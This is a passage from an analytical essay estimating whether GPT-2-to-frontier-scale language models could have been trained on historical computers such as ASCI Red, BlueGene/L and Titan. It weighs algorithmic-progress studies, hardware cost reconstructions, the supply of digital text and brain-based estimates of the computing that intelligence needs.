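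Their explanation for the gap is that one change matters more the more compute a developer has. Before 2017 the leading language models were often LSTMs, a kind of network published in 1997 that reads one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

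loss − 1.9 = A ÷ computeᵅ

The 1.9 is an estimate of the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A transformer with components from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the later refinements gave nearly the same modest gain at every size.

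The curves give a total gain of 3,360 when extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the level of notable models in 2023. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between parameters and text for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but much closer to it than 76 is.

Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP at perhaps a factor of 20. If they are right, owners of small machines could never have obtained most of the headline gain. A Pentium Pro delivers about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in a year at one-third utilisation, and the 1970s supercomputer delivers 3 × 10¹⁶ in ten years. On such machines, the methods of 2023 would have given a gain in the tens. The calculation about McCarthy's claim also uses the wrong starting point, because GPT-2 was a transformer. Its 10²¹ FLOP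 already reflects the gain from replacing LSTMs, so only improvements made after 2019 can reduce that number.

The obvious weakness is the extrapolation, since the largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ FLOP and the conclusion concerns models that used 100,000 times as much. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even if the curves still have to match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The figure of 29 is also partly an extrapolation, because by the fitted curve an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach that loss. The networks also saw only 128 tokens at a time, which probably favors the LSTM, because LSTMs are poor at retaining information from much earlier in a text. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues concede that nobody has put as much effort into tuning large LSTMs as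 into tuning transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might fall less far behind than theirs did.

These doubts mostly concern large models, however. For old machines, the important result is the small gain at small scale, which Gundlach and colleagues measured directly. A better reason for caution is that small networks of other kinds have gained more. As Gundlach and colleagues note, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that better methods had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 in seven years. Matching AlexNet then took about 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same level at which language models gained perhaps a factor of 20 over eleven years.

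### Higher estimates, and who made the data

More recent estimates of progress are higher. Epoch AI's "Rosetta Stone" paper of 2025 combined many benchmarks into one scale of ability and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level falls several-fold a year, somewhat faster than in earlier work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published much higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several ability levels, the paper fits a line through the 2023–2025 models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold in an average weighted by the author's judgement. For the following year MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200.

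Some of this result comes from how it was measured. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a reader called it an overestimate, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in the institute's newsletter, collects estimates of efficiency gains from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and settles on about tenfold, with a likely range from 2 to 50. The piece expresses unease about that number. GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two networks do not look different enough to explain such a gain.

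The missing ingredient may be text, particularly text that larger models wrote or selected. A developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, for about 3 per cent of the training compute. But BERT had to be trained first, so anyone starting from nothing would have needed about 103 per cent of BERT's training compute. The MIRI analysis concerns what it calls catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to do what another model has already done. It can reasonably leave out the compute used to train the larger model, but a programme in 1995 would have had no larger model to learn from.

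It is hard to say how much of the measured progress depends on such help. Epoch AI points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and artificial text and still found very fast progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained networks on ordinary web text, using each year's published recipe and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run and compared the networks' scores on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold, but together they improved it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, far below MIRI's estimate.

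The newer collections were mostly better selections from the same crawl of the web, but some selections also rely on trained models. Patel and Han give the example of a classifier that predicts which texts will improve a network's performance. They caution that small networks may benefit more from clean text because they have less room for rubbish, and that many changes to the recipes were meant to keep very large runs from failing, a benefit that small runs don't reveal. They did not test artificial text.

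The 15-fold gain is more useful than the 60-fold annual gain for judging claims that advanced AI was possible on old machines. It is measured from a baseline that uses GPT-2's training recipe and text, and a large machine of the late 1990s could have handled runs of this size.

### A language model on a Pentium II

In December 2024 the company EXO Labs ran language models on a Windows 98 computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II and 128 megabytes of memory. News reports accurately described this as a modern AI running on a PC from the 1990s, but the models were not trained on such a machine.

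A model with 260,000 parameters produced 39 tokens a second, faster than anyone reads, and one with 15 million parameters produced about one token a second. Both write short children's stories in simple words. EXO Labs also reported that Llama 3.2 1B, a general model from Meta with 1.2 billion parameters, produced 0.0093 tokens a second. At that speed, each token takes nearly two minutes, and a reply of 100 tokens takes about three hours.

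Training is far slower. At one-third utilisation, this PC would need five months to train the smallest model on a billion tokens, so a hobbyist could have done it in 1998. The 15-million-parameter model would need more than eleven years for one pass through its training stories. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B on up to nine trillion tokens, which would take the PC about 18 million years.

None of the three models could have come from the hardware of the 1990s alone. The children's stories come from TinyStories, which Microsoft researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write to be simple enough for very small networks to learn from. Meta made its model by cutting down a larger one and training it partly on the outputs of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The demonstration therefore supports a narrow version of the claim about old machines. A 1998 PC could have run a finished program that writes simple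 English, but nobody then knew how to create such a program. This matters more for a hidden deployment, since an organisation that trained a model on one large machine could have run small copies on ordinary computers.

### The falling cost of GPT-2

Reproductions of GPT-2 are a good test of progress because the target stays the same. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's original run took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which would have cost about $43,000 at cloud prices at the time. He has since matched the original model's results twice, using software he published.

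| Run | Machine | Time | Cost | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $43,000 | about 10²¹ FLOP |
| Karpathy, July 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Karpathy, January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3 hours | $73 | about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The 2024 run kept GPT-2's design and size. The 2026 run used a newer design, and its only goal was to match GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. The table's compute figure for the 2026 run assumes that the chips reached half their peak speed.

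Over the whole period the cost fell almost 600-fold. Lower compute requirements and cheaper compute each accounted for a factor of about 25, although uncertainty about GPT-2's original training could shift the split by a factor of a few. The two later runs used the same machine, so nearly all of the eightfold saving in time came from better methods and text. By March 2026 Karpathy's project had brought the time below two hours. Switching to a different collection of web text alone saved about 45 minutes.

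A public contest controls the conditions more strictly. Volunteers compete to train a network to the level of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in the least time, using eight H100s and a fixed collection of text. The record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three within about a year. The number of tokens fell from 10 billion to less than one billion, so most of the improvement came from needing less training rather than from using the chips better. This is a larger gain from methods alone than Gundlach and colleagues or Patel and Han found, at a scale below 10¹⁹ FLOP. The contestants tuned everything for a single target, and some of their tricks may not work elsewhere, but the result suggests that small-scale training still had more room for improvement than the ablations of older components imply.

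ASCI Red would have taken about 53 years to train GPT-2 with OpenAI's methods, and a little over two years with the recipe of January 2026, if it could have run that recipe at one-third of its peak speed. Its owners would also have needed the recipe, which rests on decades of published experiments, and a text collection filtered with the help of a 70-billion-parameter model.

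## Cost reconstructions: what the machines of 1946 to 2012 could have trained

ASCI Red would have needed decades to train GPT-2 with OpenAI's methods, but a programme with enough money could have bought more than one ASCI Red. Two blog posts help estimate the cost. One calculates what a frontier model would have cost on the hardware of 1946 and 2012, and the other estimates how long the fastest computer of 2005 would have taken to train GPT-2. Both contain errors, but they give enough of their inputs for readers to correct the errors.

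### A frontier run at the prices of 1946, 2012 and 2026

*How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, a 2026 post from the research group MIT FutureTech, estimates the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run on hardware from different years. The group chose ENIAC, the US Army's programmable electronic computer, for 1946 and Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, for 2012. It assumed rented H100 GPUs for 2026.

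ENIAC cost $487,000 and ran for nine years. It drew 150 kilowatts, which at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $237,000. Running continuously at 500 FLOP/s, it could have performed 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP in its lifetime, so the run would take 700 trillion ENIACs. Multiplying that number by the cost of one ENIAC, including electricity, and by 16.93 for inflation gives $8.6 × 10²¹, which MIT FutureTech rounds to 9 × 10²¹. The table shows the same steps for the other hardware.

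| | ENIAC, 1946 | Titan, 2012 | One H100, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed after losses | 500 FLOP/s | 6.75 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| Time in use | 9 years | 7 years | 1 hour |
| Price or rent | $487,000 | $97 million | $1.50 |
| Electricity | $237,000 | $30 million | included |
| FLOP delivered | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| **Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 dollars** | **9 × 10²¹** | **12 billion** | **105 million** |

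MIT FutureTech estimates the 1946 cost at 70 million times the present output of the world economy. The estimate covers arithmetic alone, since ENIAC could store only twenty ten-digit numbers. The ENIACs required would also have drawn about 600 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The cost estimate for Titan is too high for a neural network because it uses the machine's speed on 64-bit numbers, while the H100's speed is for 16-bit numbers. Researchers in 2012 trained networks at 32 bits. At that precision, Titan's graphics chips had a combined peak of 7.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 2.7 times the speed MIT FutureTech used, which lowers the cost to about $4.5 billion.

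### Cheaper hardware and higher spending

MIT FutureTech uses these prices to argue that expensive computing held AI back for most of its history. According to the post, the cost of the run fell 719 trillion-fold between ENIAC and Titan, but the post's own dollar figures give a factor of 719 billion. With that correction, computing per dollar grew by 51 per cent a year for 66 years, close to the 55 per cent that Nordhaus found for 1940 to 2001.

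The post compares this gain with the growth of "compute investment", using growth rates of 1.5-fold a year from 1946 to 2012 and 4.3-fold a year since. It concludes that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment before 2012. With the error corrected, the two grew by similar amounts, 720 billion-fold for efficiency and 420 billion-fold for investment.

The investment rates are also a problem because they are almost certainly growth rates for training compute, not spending. The post gives no source, but the rates match Epoch AI's figures for the training compute of important models. If spending had grown 4.3-fold a year from the $3,000 computer that trained AlexNet, a leading AI developer's machine would have cost about $500 billion by 2025, about 70 times the price of Colossus.

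Training compute equals spending times computing per dollar, so dividing one growth factor by the other gives the growth in spending on each model:

| Growth factor | 1946–2012 | 2012–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 420 billion | 740 million |
| Computing per dollar | 720 billion | 114 |
| **Spending per model** | **0.6** | **6.5 million** |

On these figures, spending per model hardly changed for 66 years, and cheaper hardware accounts for all the growth in training compute. This supports MIT FutureTech's argument better than the published comparison does. The figure of 0.6 is very rough, because a growth rate of 1.55 instead of 1.5 would raise it to 5, and nobody was training networks in 1946. Such errors are too small to affect the contrast with the years since 2012.

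### BlueGene/L and GPT-2

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight looks at a much smaller model, GPT-2, and estimates that BlueGene/L at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, the world's fastest listed computer in 2005, would have taken 41 days to train it. This assumes that the machine ran at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and that training GPT-2 took 10²¹ FLOP. The four estimates of GPT-2's training compute that Dynomight considered range from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would give training times of 8 to 103 days.

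This calculation uses the speed BlueGene/L reached on the Linpack benchmark. TOP500 (2005) gives 2.806 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for Linpack and 3.67 × 10¹⁴ for the theoretical peak. Training would probably have run more slowly than Linpack. It would have taken 165 days at a quarter of the Linpack speed, or 126 days at a quarter of the peak.

MIT FutureTech also assumed 25 per cent utilisation for Titan, relying on two language models for the figure. *Delivering Insight*, a history of the American weapons laboratories' supercomputing programme, provides better evidence for it. The book describes a simulation of molten tantalum solidifying that ran for seven hours on BlueGene/L at more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 27 per cent of peak. The simulation won a prize, so ordinary programs may well have had lower utilisation.

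Memory and networking would not have prevented the run. BlueGene/L had 65,536 nodes with half a gigabyte of memory each. Training GPT-2 takes 24 gigabytes, or about 190 megabytes per node if 128 nodes share one copy. The machine could then hold 512 copies, each processing one passage of 1,024 tokens per step. The arithmetic for a step would take about 50 seconds at a quarter of peak speed. With every layer split over 128 nodes, each node would receive about 2.5 gigabytes per step, which would take about 14 seconds over just one of its six links to neighbouring nodes.

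Dynomight puts BlueGene/L's price at $290 million, which is too high. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002) shows that this sum paid for both BlueGene/L and a second computer, Purple. Tech Monitor gives BlueGene/L's price as $0.28 "per gigaflops" and Purple's as $1.90. Those prices make sense only per megaflop (a million FLOP/s). The totals are then about $100 million for BlueGene/L and $190 million for Purple, which together match the contract.

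### Four models on three machines

The next table applies the same calculation to all four yardsticks and adds ASCI Red and Titan, with every machine running at 25 per cent of its peak speed. Prices are in the dollars of the time and cover enough machines to finish within a year. Electricity is for the run itself, in gigawatt-hours (GWh, a million kilowatt-hours) or terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand GWh).

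| Model | Machine | Time on one machine | Machines to finish in a year | Price | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ASCI Red, 1997 | 69 years | 70 | $3.9 billion | 520 GWh |
| | BlueGene/L, 2005 | 126 days | 1 | $100 million | 4 GWh |
| | Titan, 2012 | 41 hours | 1 | $97 million | 0.3 GWh |
| GPT-3 | ASCI Red | 22,000 years | 22,000 | $1.2 trillion | 160 TWh |
| | BlueGene/L | 108 years | 109 | $11 billion | 1.4 TWh |
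| | Titan | 18 months | 2 | $190 million | 0.1 TWh |
| GPT-4 | ASCI Red | 1.4 million years | 1.4 million | $76 trillion | 10,000 TWh |
| | BlueGene/L | 6,900 years | 6,900 | $690 billion | 87 TWh |
| | Titan | 94 years | 94 | $9.1 billion | 7 TWh |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | ASCI Red | 6.9 million years | 6.9 million | $380 trillion | 52,000 TWh |
| | BlueGene/L | 35,000 years | 35,000 | $3.5 trillion | 430 TWh |
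| | Titan | 470 years | 470 | $46 billion | 34 TWh |

ASCI Red's peak speed of 1.83 × 10¹² FLOP/s comes from TOP500's *ASCI Red*, and its price of $55 million from *Department of Energy Does Not Effectively Manage Its Supercomputers* (1998), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. *Delivering Insight* puts the machine's power use at 1.6 megawatts, while Oil IT Journal's *Father Christmas visits the DOE* (1997) gives 850 kilowatts and 300 tons of air conditioning. That much air conditioning removes about a megawatt of heat, so the table uses 850 kilowatts as the more likely figure for the computer alone.

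For Titan, the table gives a cost of $46 billion, while MIT FutureTech gives $12 billion. MIT FutureTech spreads each machine's price over seven years of use, so its estimate requires only 67 Titans. A programme that wanted its model within a year would have to buy all 470.

Buying the machines is only part of the cost. GAO found that between 1994 and 1997 the Department of Energy's laboratories spent about $300 million on new supercomputers and $526 million on running the ones they had. Adding running costs could therefore easily double the figures in the table.

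Training GPT-2 was possible in principle in 1997, but it would have taken seventy ASCI Reds. These would have cost about as much as the whole supercomputing programme that included ASCI Red, which GAO put at $4 billion over fifteen years. By GAO's figures, they would have had about five times the capacity of all the world's known supercomputers, with 640,000 processors working on one task. GPT-3 was out of reach because it would have taken 200 million Pentium Pros, roughly two and a half times the number of personal computers sold worldwide that year.

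Using idle time on existing machines would have been cheaper than buying new ones. GAO reported that ASCI Red's processors were busy for about 43 per cent of the time, though the Department of Energy objected that this measure ignores other limits, such as memory. Using all the remaining time, ASCI Red would have needed about 120 years to train GPT-2. If BlueGene/L had been idle for the same share of the time, it could have trained GPT-2 in about seven months using only its idle time.

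Titan was a much larger step towards modern models than its place in the table suggests. Using 32-bit arithmetic, it could have trained GPT-3 in about 200 days, eight years before OpenAI did. It had 710 terabytes of memory (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *ORNL Supercomputer Named World's Most Powerful*, 2012), about 250 times what GPT-3 needs in training.

### If the methods had been better

All these times assume the methods the models' developers used. The table below shows how long one machine would have taken if better methods had cut the compute needed by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

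| Model | Compute cut by | ASCI Red | BlueGene/L | Titan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 | 8 months | 30 hours | 25 minutes |
| | 1,000 | 25 days | 3 hours | 2.5 minutes |
| GPT-3 | 100 | 220 years | 13 months | 5 days |
| | 1,000 | 22 years | 40 days | 13 hours |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 14,000 years | 69 years | 11 months |
| | 1,000 | 1,400 years | 7 years | 34 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 | 69,000 years | 350 years | 5 years |
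| | 1,000 | 6,900 years | 35 years | 6 months |

For GPT-2, even the factor of 100 is generous, since Karpathy's January 2026 recipe cut the compute only about 25-fold. The possible saving is less certain for GPT-3 and GPT-4, because some improvements may help large models more than small ones.

If a better method had cut the computation needed by a factor of 1,000, seven BlueGene/Ls, costing about $700 million in total, could have matched GPT-4's training in a year. A government could have afforded that in 2005, so for that date the argument against a hidden GPT-4 depends on what people knew as well as on hardware. Even with the same reduction, ASCI Red would have needed 22 years to train GPT-3. The training would also have required almost five times ASCI Red's memory, so the better method would have had to produce a much smaller network.

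### A frontier run on every computer in the world

The world's total computing capacity is an upper limit on what any buyer could have used. By Hilbert and López's estimates, all the general-purpose devices in use in 1993 would have taken 720 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, even if every instruction had done one useful operation. The devices in use in 2007 would have taken 181 days.

At 25 per cent utilisation, the times are about 2,900 years and two years. No programme in 1993, however rich or secret, could have trained a frontier model with anything like present methods. A method a thousand times more efficient would have cut the 2,900 years to nearly three, but would still have needed every computer on Earth.

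### Why nobody trained GPT-2 in 2005

The hardware argument is weakest for GPT-2 in 2005, when one machine that a government already owned was fast enough. An agency that wanted another like it would have needed $100 million and a building with 1.4 megawatts of power. Agencies had no obligation to report their best machines to the TOP500 list. The November 2005 list includes two American computers whose owner appears only as "Government Classified", but each had a peak of 6.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s and would have taken about 19 years to train GPT-2.

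Dynomight considers two obvious explanations for why Livermore did not train a language model, which are that nobody had invented the transformer or the modern methods of training one, and that the laboratory's job was nuclear weapons. Dynomight accepts both but thinks they only raise the further questions of why nobody had invented these things and why nobody built such a machine for language.

Dynomight's proposed answer is that nobody knew there was anything to gain. When the United States decided in 1961 to go to the Moon, engineers knew the physics and everybody knew what success would look like. In 2000, nobody knew how to make language models much better, how much that would cost or how useful the result would be. Progress came in small steps as cheaper computing let more people afford experiments, promising results attracted researchers and money, and the newcomers had further ideas.

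To show how much the missing knowledge mattered, Dynomight imagines that civilisation collapses and its descendants rebuild the technology of 2005. All they remember about language models is that 10²¹ FLOP and a great deal of text are enough to make a useful one. Dynomight thinks they would probably build one earlier than we did, but admits this is debatable.

MIT FutureTech also argues that ideas follow computing power, and points to how early some ideas appeared. Claude Shannon described the statistical prediction of English text in 1948. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing deep networks by 1962. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman proposed predicting the next word with a recurrent network, an ancestor of the LSTM. That year Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr complained that slow computers kept neural networks small.

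These examples show that researchers had good starting points and felt short of computing power, but not that a faster computer would quickly have led to the transformer. The experience of Coates and colleagues with their largest network suggests that it would not have. A secret programme would have had few people to experiment, though it might still have been lucky or unusually confident.

### How much digital text there was

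A reader who commented on Dynomight's post raised another problem. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text taken from more than 8 million documents, and the reader doubted that so much was available in 2005. Forty gigabytes is about 7 billion English words, or some 9 billion tokens. (That is only a third of the figure in *Inverse Scaling*, so the number of times OpenAI's model read its text is uncertain as well.)

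The research collections of the 1990s were far smaller. The British National Corpus, finished in 1994, has 100 million words of British writing and speech, and a collection of American news from 1995 has about 350 million. English Gigaword, a news collection from 2003, was the standard large resource in 2005. The web grew much faster than any of these. The table compares approximate sizes.

| Text | Words |
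|---|---|
| British National Corpus, 1994 | 100 million |
| American news collection, 1995 | 350 million |
| Pages indexed by the search engine AltaVista, December 1995 | 8 billion |
| English Gigaword, 2003 | 1.8 billion |
| Web text that Google used to count word sequences, 2006 | 1 trillion |
| *Needed for GPT-2* | *7 billion* |
| *Read by GPT-3 in training* | *225 billion* |
| *Needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter* | *15 trillion* |

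In 1995, collecting enough text from the web to train GPT-2 would have taken nearly every indexed page, including duplicates and junk. A programme could instead have used newspapers, which commercial archives already sold in digital form. A large daily newspaper prints perhaps 30 million words a year, so ten years of about 23 newspapers would have been enough.

The programme could also have paid people to type the text. At 50 words a minute, typing 7 billion words would take about 1,200 person-years and, at $10 an hour, cost about $23 million, a small sum compared with the $3.9 billion for the computers. Typing GPT-3's text would take 37,500 person-years and cost about $750 million. A state could afford that, but would find it hard to keep the project secret.

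By 2005 a search company had more than enough text for GPT-3, though not for a frontier model. In 2007, Google researchers described language models for translation built from about two trillion words of web text. The models were based on counts of sequences of up to five words. Google had the text, many computers and a commercial reason to want better language models, but its researchers didn't publish the transformer until a decade later.

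## Theoretical estimates of the least computing that intelligence needs

The training times in the cost reconstructions are calculated for a network that learns roughly as GPT-2 or GPT-3 did. A different method might need far less computing, and nobody has proved a lower limit. Several researchers think the limit is very low, and that old machines were fast enough and only ideas were missing. If they are right, a secret programme could have been small, cheap and easy to hide.

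### Heavy computing as a sign of ignorance

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier, about 1977, were fast enough for intelligence. He reasoned that if a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as people, its programmers do not understand the mental mechanisms that do the task efficiently.

McCarthy's main example was chess. By his account, beating a world champion by brute force took a machine that could examine 200 million positions a second. He expected that programmers who understood human play better could match its performance with far less computation. He complained that competitions had diverted the field, and compared this to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races.

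McCarthy was largely right about chess. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of McCarthy's figure. It was better at choosing which moves to examine and at judging the resulting positions. But programmers find many such improvements by running thousands of test games between versions of a program, usually on computers faster than a phone.

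McCarthy thought that people divide a Go position into smaller ones, and that programs played badly because they lacked this mechanism. But in 2017 Google's AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players without anyone having programmed the mechanism. It did so after playing about five million games against itself, which took an enormous amount of computation.

### A requirement that falls as knowledge grows

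*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) gives the most developed version of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, separates three quantities: the computing power available, people's knowledge of how to build AI, and the computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot on a graph. The computing power needed falls as knowledge grows, and to illustrate how far it could fall, he imagines a "Textbook from the Future" that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

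He has two main reasons for thinking that the human brain uses more computation than necessary. One is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take no more than about 100 sequential steps in the time it needs to recognise a face. It makes up for this by doing a vast number of operations at once. A fast processor can do a thousand parallel steps one after another, but a thousand slow units cannot speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. A chip could therefore do some tasks with far fewer operations than the brain uses.

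The other reason is that evolution leaves a lot of waste. Yudkowsky puts the brain's energy use at about half a million times the physical minimum for its computation. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, an enzyme more than 1.5 billion years old that wastes almost nothing. Human intelligence is much younger than neurons, so he doubts that the brain's "software" is even 1 per cent efficient.

The argument about slow neurons is sound, but it does not show that the tasks that make up intelligence are among those a chip could do with less computing. The energy argument is weaker. Neurons use a lot of energy to pump ions in and out, but we cannot infer from this how many operations a good algorithm would need. Neither argument leads to a figure anywhere near the speed of a 1995 home computer.

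Yudkowsky has guessed elsewhere that people might need a hundred years, or a thousand, to get close to that limit. His claim is about what is eventually possible, so it gives little support to the idea that an AI existed in 1995, when no one had the textbook. He also writes that researchers could do little with extra computing power before deep learning. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 models. A single larger model would not have done better, because wider networks helped little and deeper ones did not work.

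His more specific expectations have been less accurate. In 2021 he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3, and he did not expect much from mixture-of-experts models, a design that many developers have since adopted. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that the paradigm change he predicted has not yet happened. Progress has come from more computing and efficiency gains within the same general approach.

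### A method that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to discover. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he cites the human brain as proof that it exists and predicts that training a system built on it will take "frighteningly little" computing compared with language models.

One objection Byrnes answers is that somebody would have found such a method already. This objection is stronger against claims about the past than against his forecast. Far more people have worked on AI since 1995 than before, with computers millions of times faster, and none of them has published a method like the one he describes. A secret group that had it in 1995 would have been more than thirty years ahead of all of them. This could happen if the method were very hard to find, but that would make it hard to explain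 how a small group with slow computers found it.

### Estimates from the retina, the synapses and the energy supply

Other researchers base their estimates on the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because its processing was unusually well understood. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ operations a second to do what the retina does. He put the whole brain at about 10,000 times that, or 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to reach human level, by about 2010.

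Yudkowsky dates the arrival of computers that matched Moravec's figure to 2008, but in 2005 BlueGene/L was already 28 times as fast as that figure. Human-level AI did not follow, so a computer of that speed was not enough without the right software.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. Joseph Carlsmith gives most weight to one that counts signals between neurons:

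- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons.
- Each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second.
- Reproducing what a synapse does with one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP.

Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software.

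Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations a second than that. Carlsmith sees less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

All these amounts of computing would probably be enough, but Carlsmith stresses that they are not minimums, since the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's. He is a philosopher by training rather than a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

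Byrnes argued in 2023 for the lower part of the range. He compared simulating every synapse to multiplying two numbers by simulating each transistor in a pocket calculator. He suggested that a programmer who understood the brain's method could run it directly with perhaps a hundredth of the computing. He called 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound and gave a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming graphics card from 2022 would be enough. The estimate assumes that researchers have already spent several years improving the method, so the first working version could need much more.

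McCarthy's claim requires a far more efficient program than any of these. A supercomputer of the late 1970s could sustain about 10⁸ FLOP/s, while the lowest estimate for the brain is 10¹³ FLOP/s. By that estimate, the supercomputer would need about 28 hours for each second of human thought. To keep up with a person, the program would have to be 100,000 times as efficient as the brain.

Memory also limits the smallest machines. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores less than 10 gigabytes of learned information, but raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. Even 10 gigabytes is about 300 times the memory of a good office PC of 1996. BlueGene/L, with about 33 terabytes, could have held either amount. It would have been too small if each of 10¹⁴ synapses needed a byte of its own, which would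 take 100 terabytes.

### A childhood and youth on BlueGene/L

A person takes about thirty years, or 10⁹ seconds, to grow up and become an expert at something. Multiplying this by the brain's speed gives an estimate of the computing a learner as efficient as a person would need for its training:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

That total is about three times GPT-3's training compute. BlueGene/L would have taken 113 years to perform it at its Linpack benchmark speed, or 86 years at its theoretical peak. With Carlsmith's lowest figure for the brain, the total is 10²² FLOP, which BlueGene/L would have finished in a little over a year at Linpack speed.

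The table gives times for single machines at a quarter of their peak speed, as in the cost reconstructions.

| Brain's speed | Total over 10⁹ seconds | ASCI Red, 1997 | BlueGene/L, 2005 | Titan, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 690 years | 3.5 years | 17 days |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10²³ FLOP | 6,900 years | 35 years | 6 months |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 69,000 years | 350 years | 5 years |
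| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.9 million years | 35,000 years | 470 years |

At the lowest estimate, four BlueGene/Ls costing about $400 million could have finished the computation within a year. The arithmetic therefore does not rule out a learner as efficient as the brain in 2005. But it is no evidence that anyone had one, because its only inputs are the speeds of brains and machines and the length of a human youth. In 1997, finishing in a year would have taken nearly 700 machines like ASCI Red, even at the lowest estimate.

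A learner of this kind would also have needed much less text than GPT-2. Someone who hears or reads ten million words a year takes in 300 million in thirty years, fewer words than the American news collection of 1995 contained. But people also learn by seeing, touching and trying things out, and a programme would have needed a substitute for that experience.

The lowest row may overstate how fast the hardware would run. A reader of Byrnes's estimate objected that chips reach their advertised speeds when they multiply matrices with few zeros, whereas most of the brain's synapses are silent at any moment. If BlueGene/L had lost as much speed as LineShine does on the HPCG benchmark, it would have needed a century instead of a year. The loss would probably have been smaller in 2005, when machines had more memory bandwidth relative to their speed.

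### What evolution had already worked out

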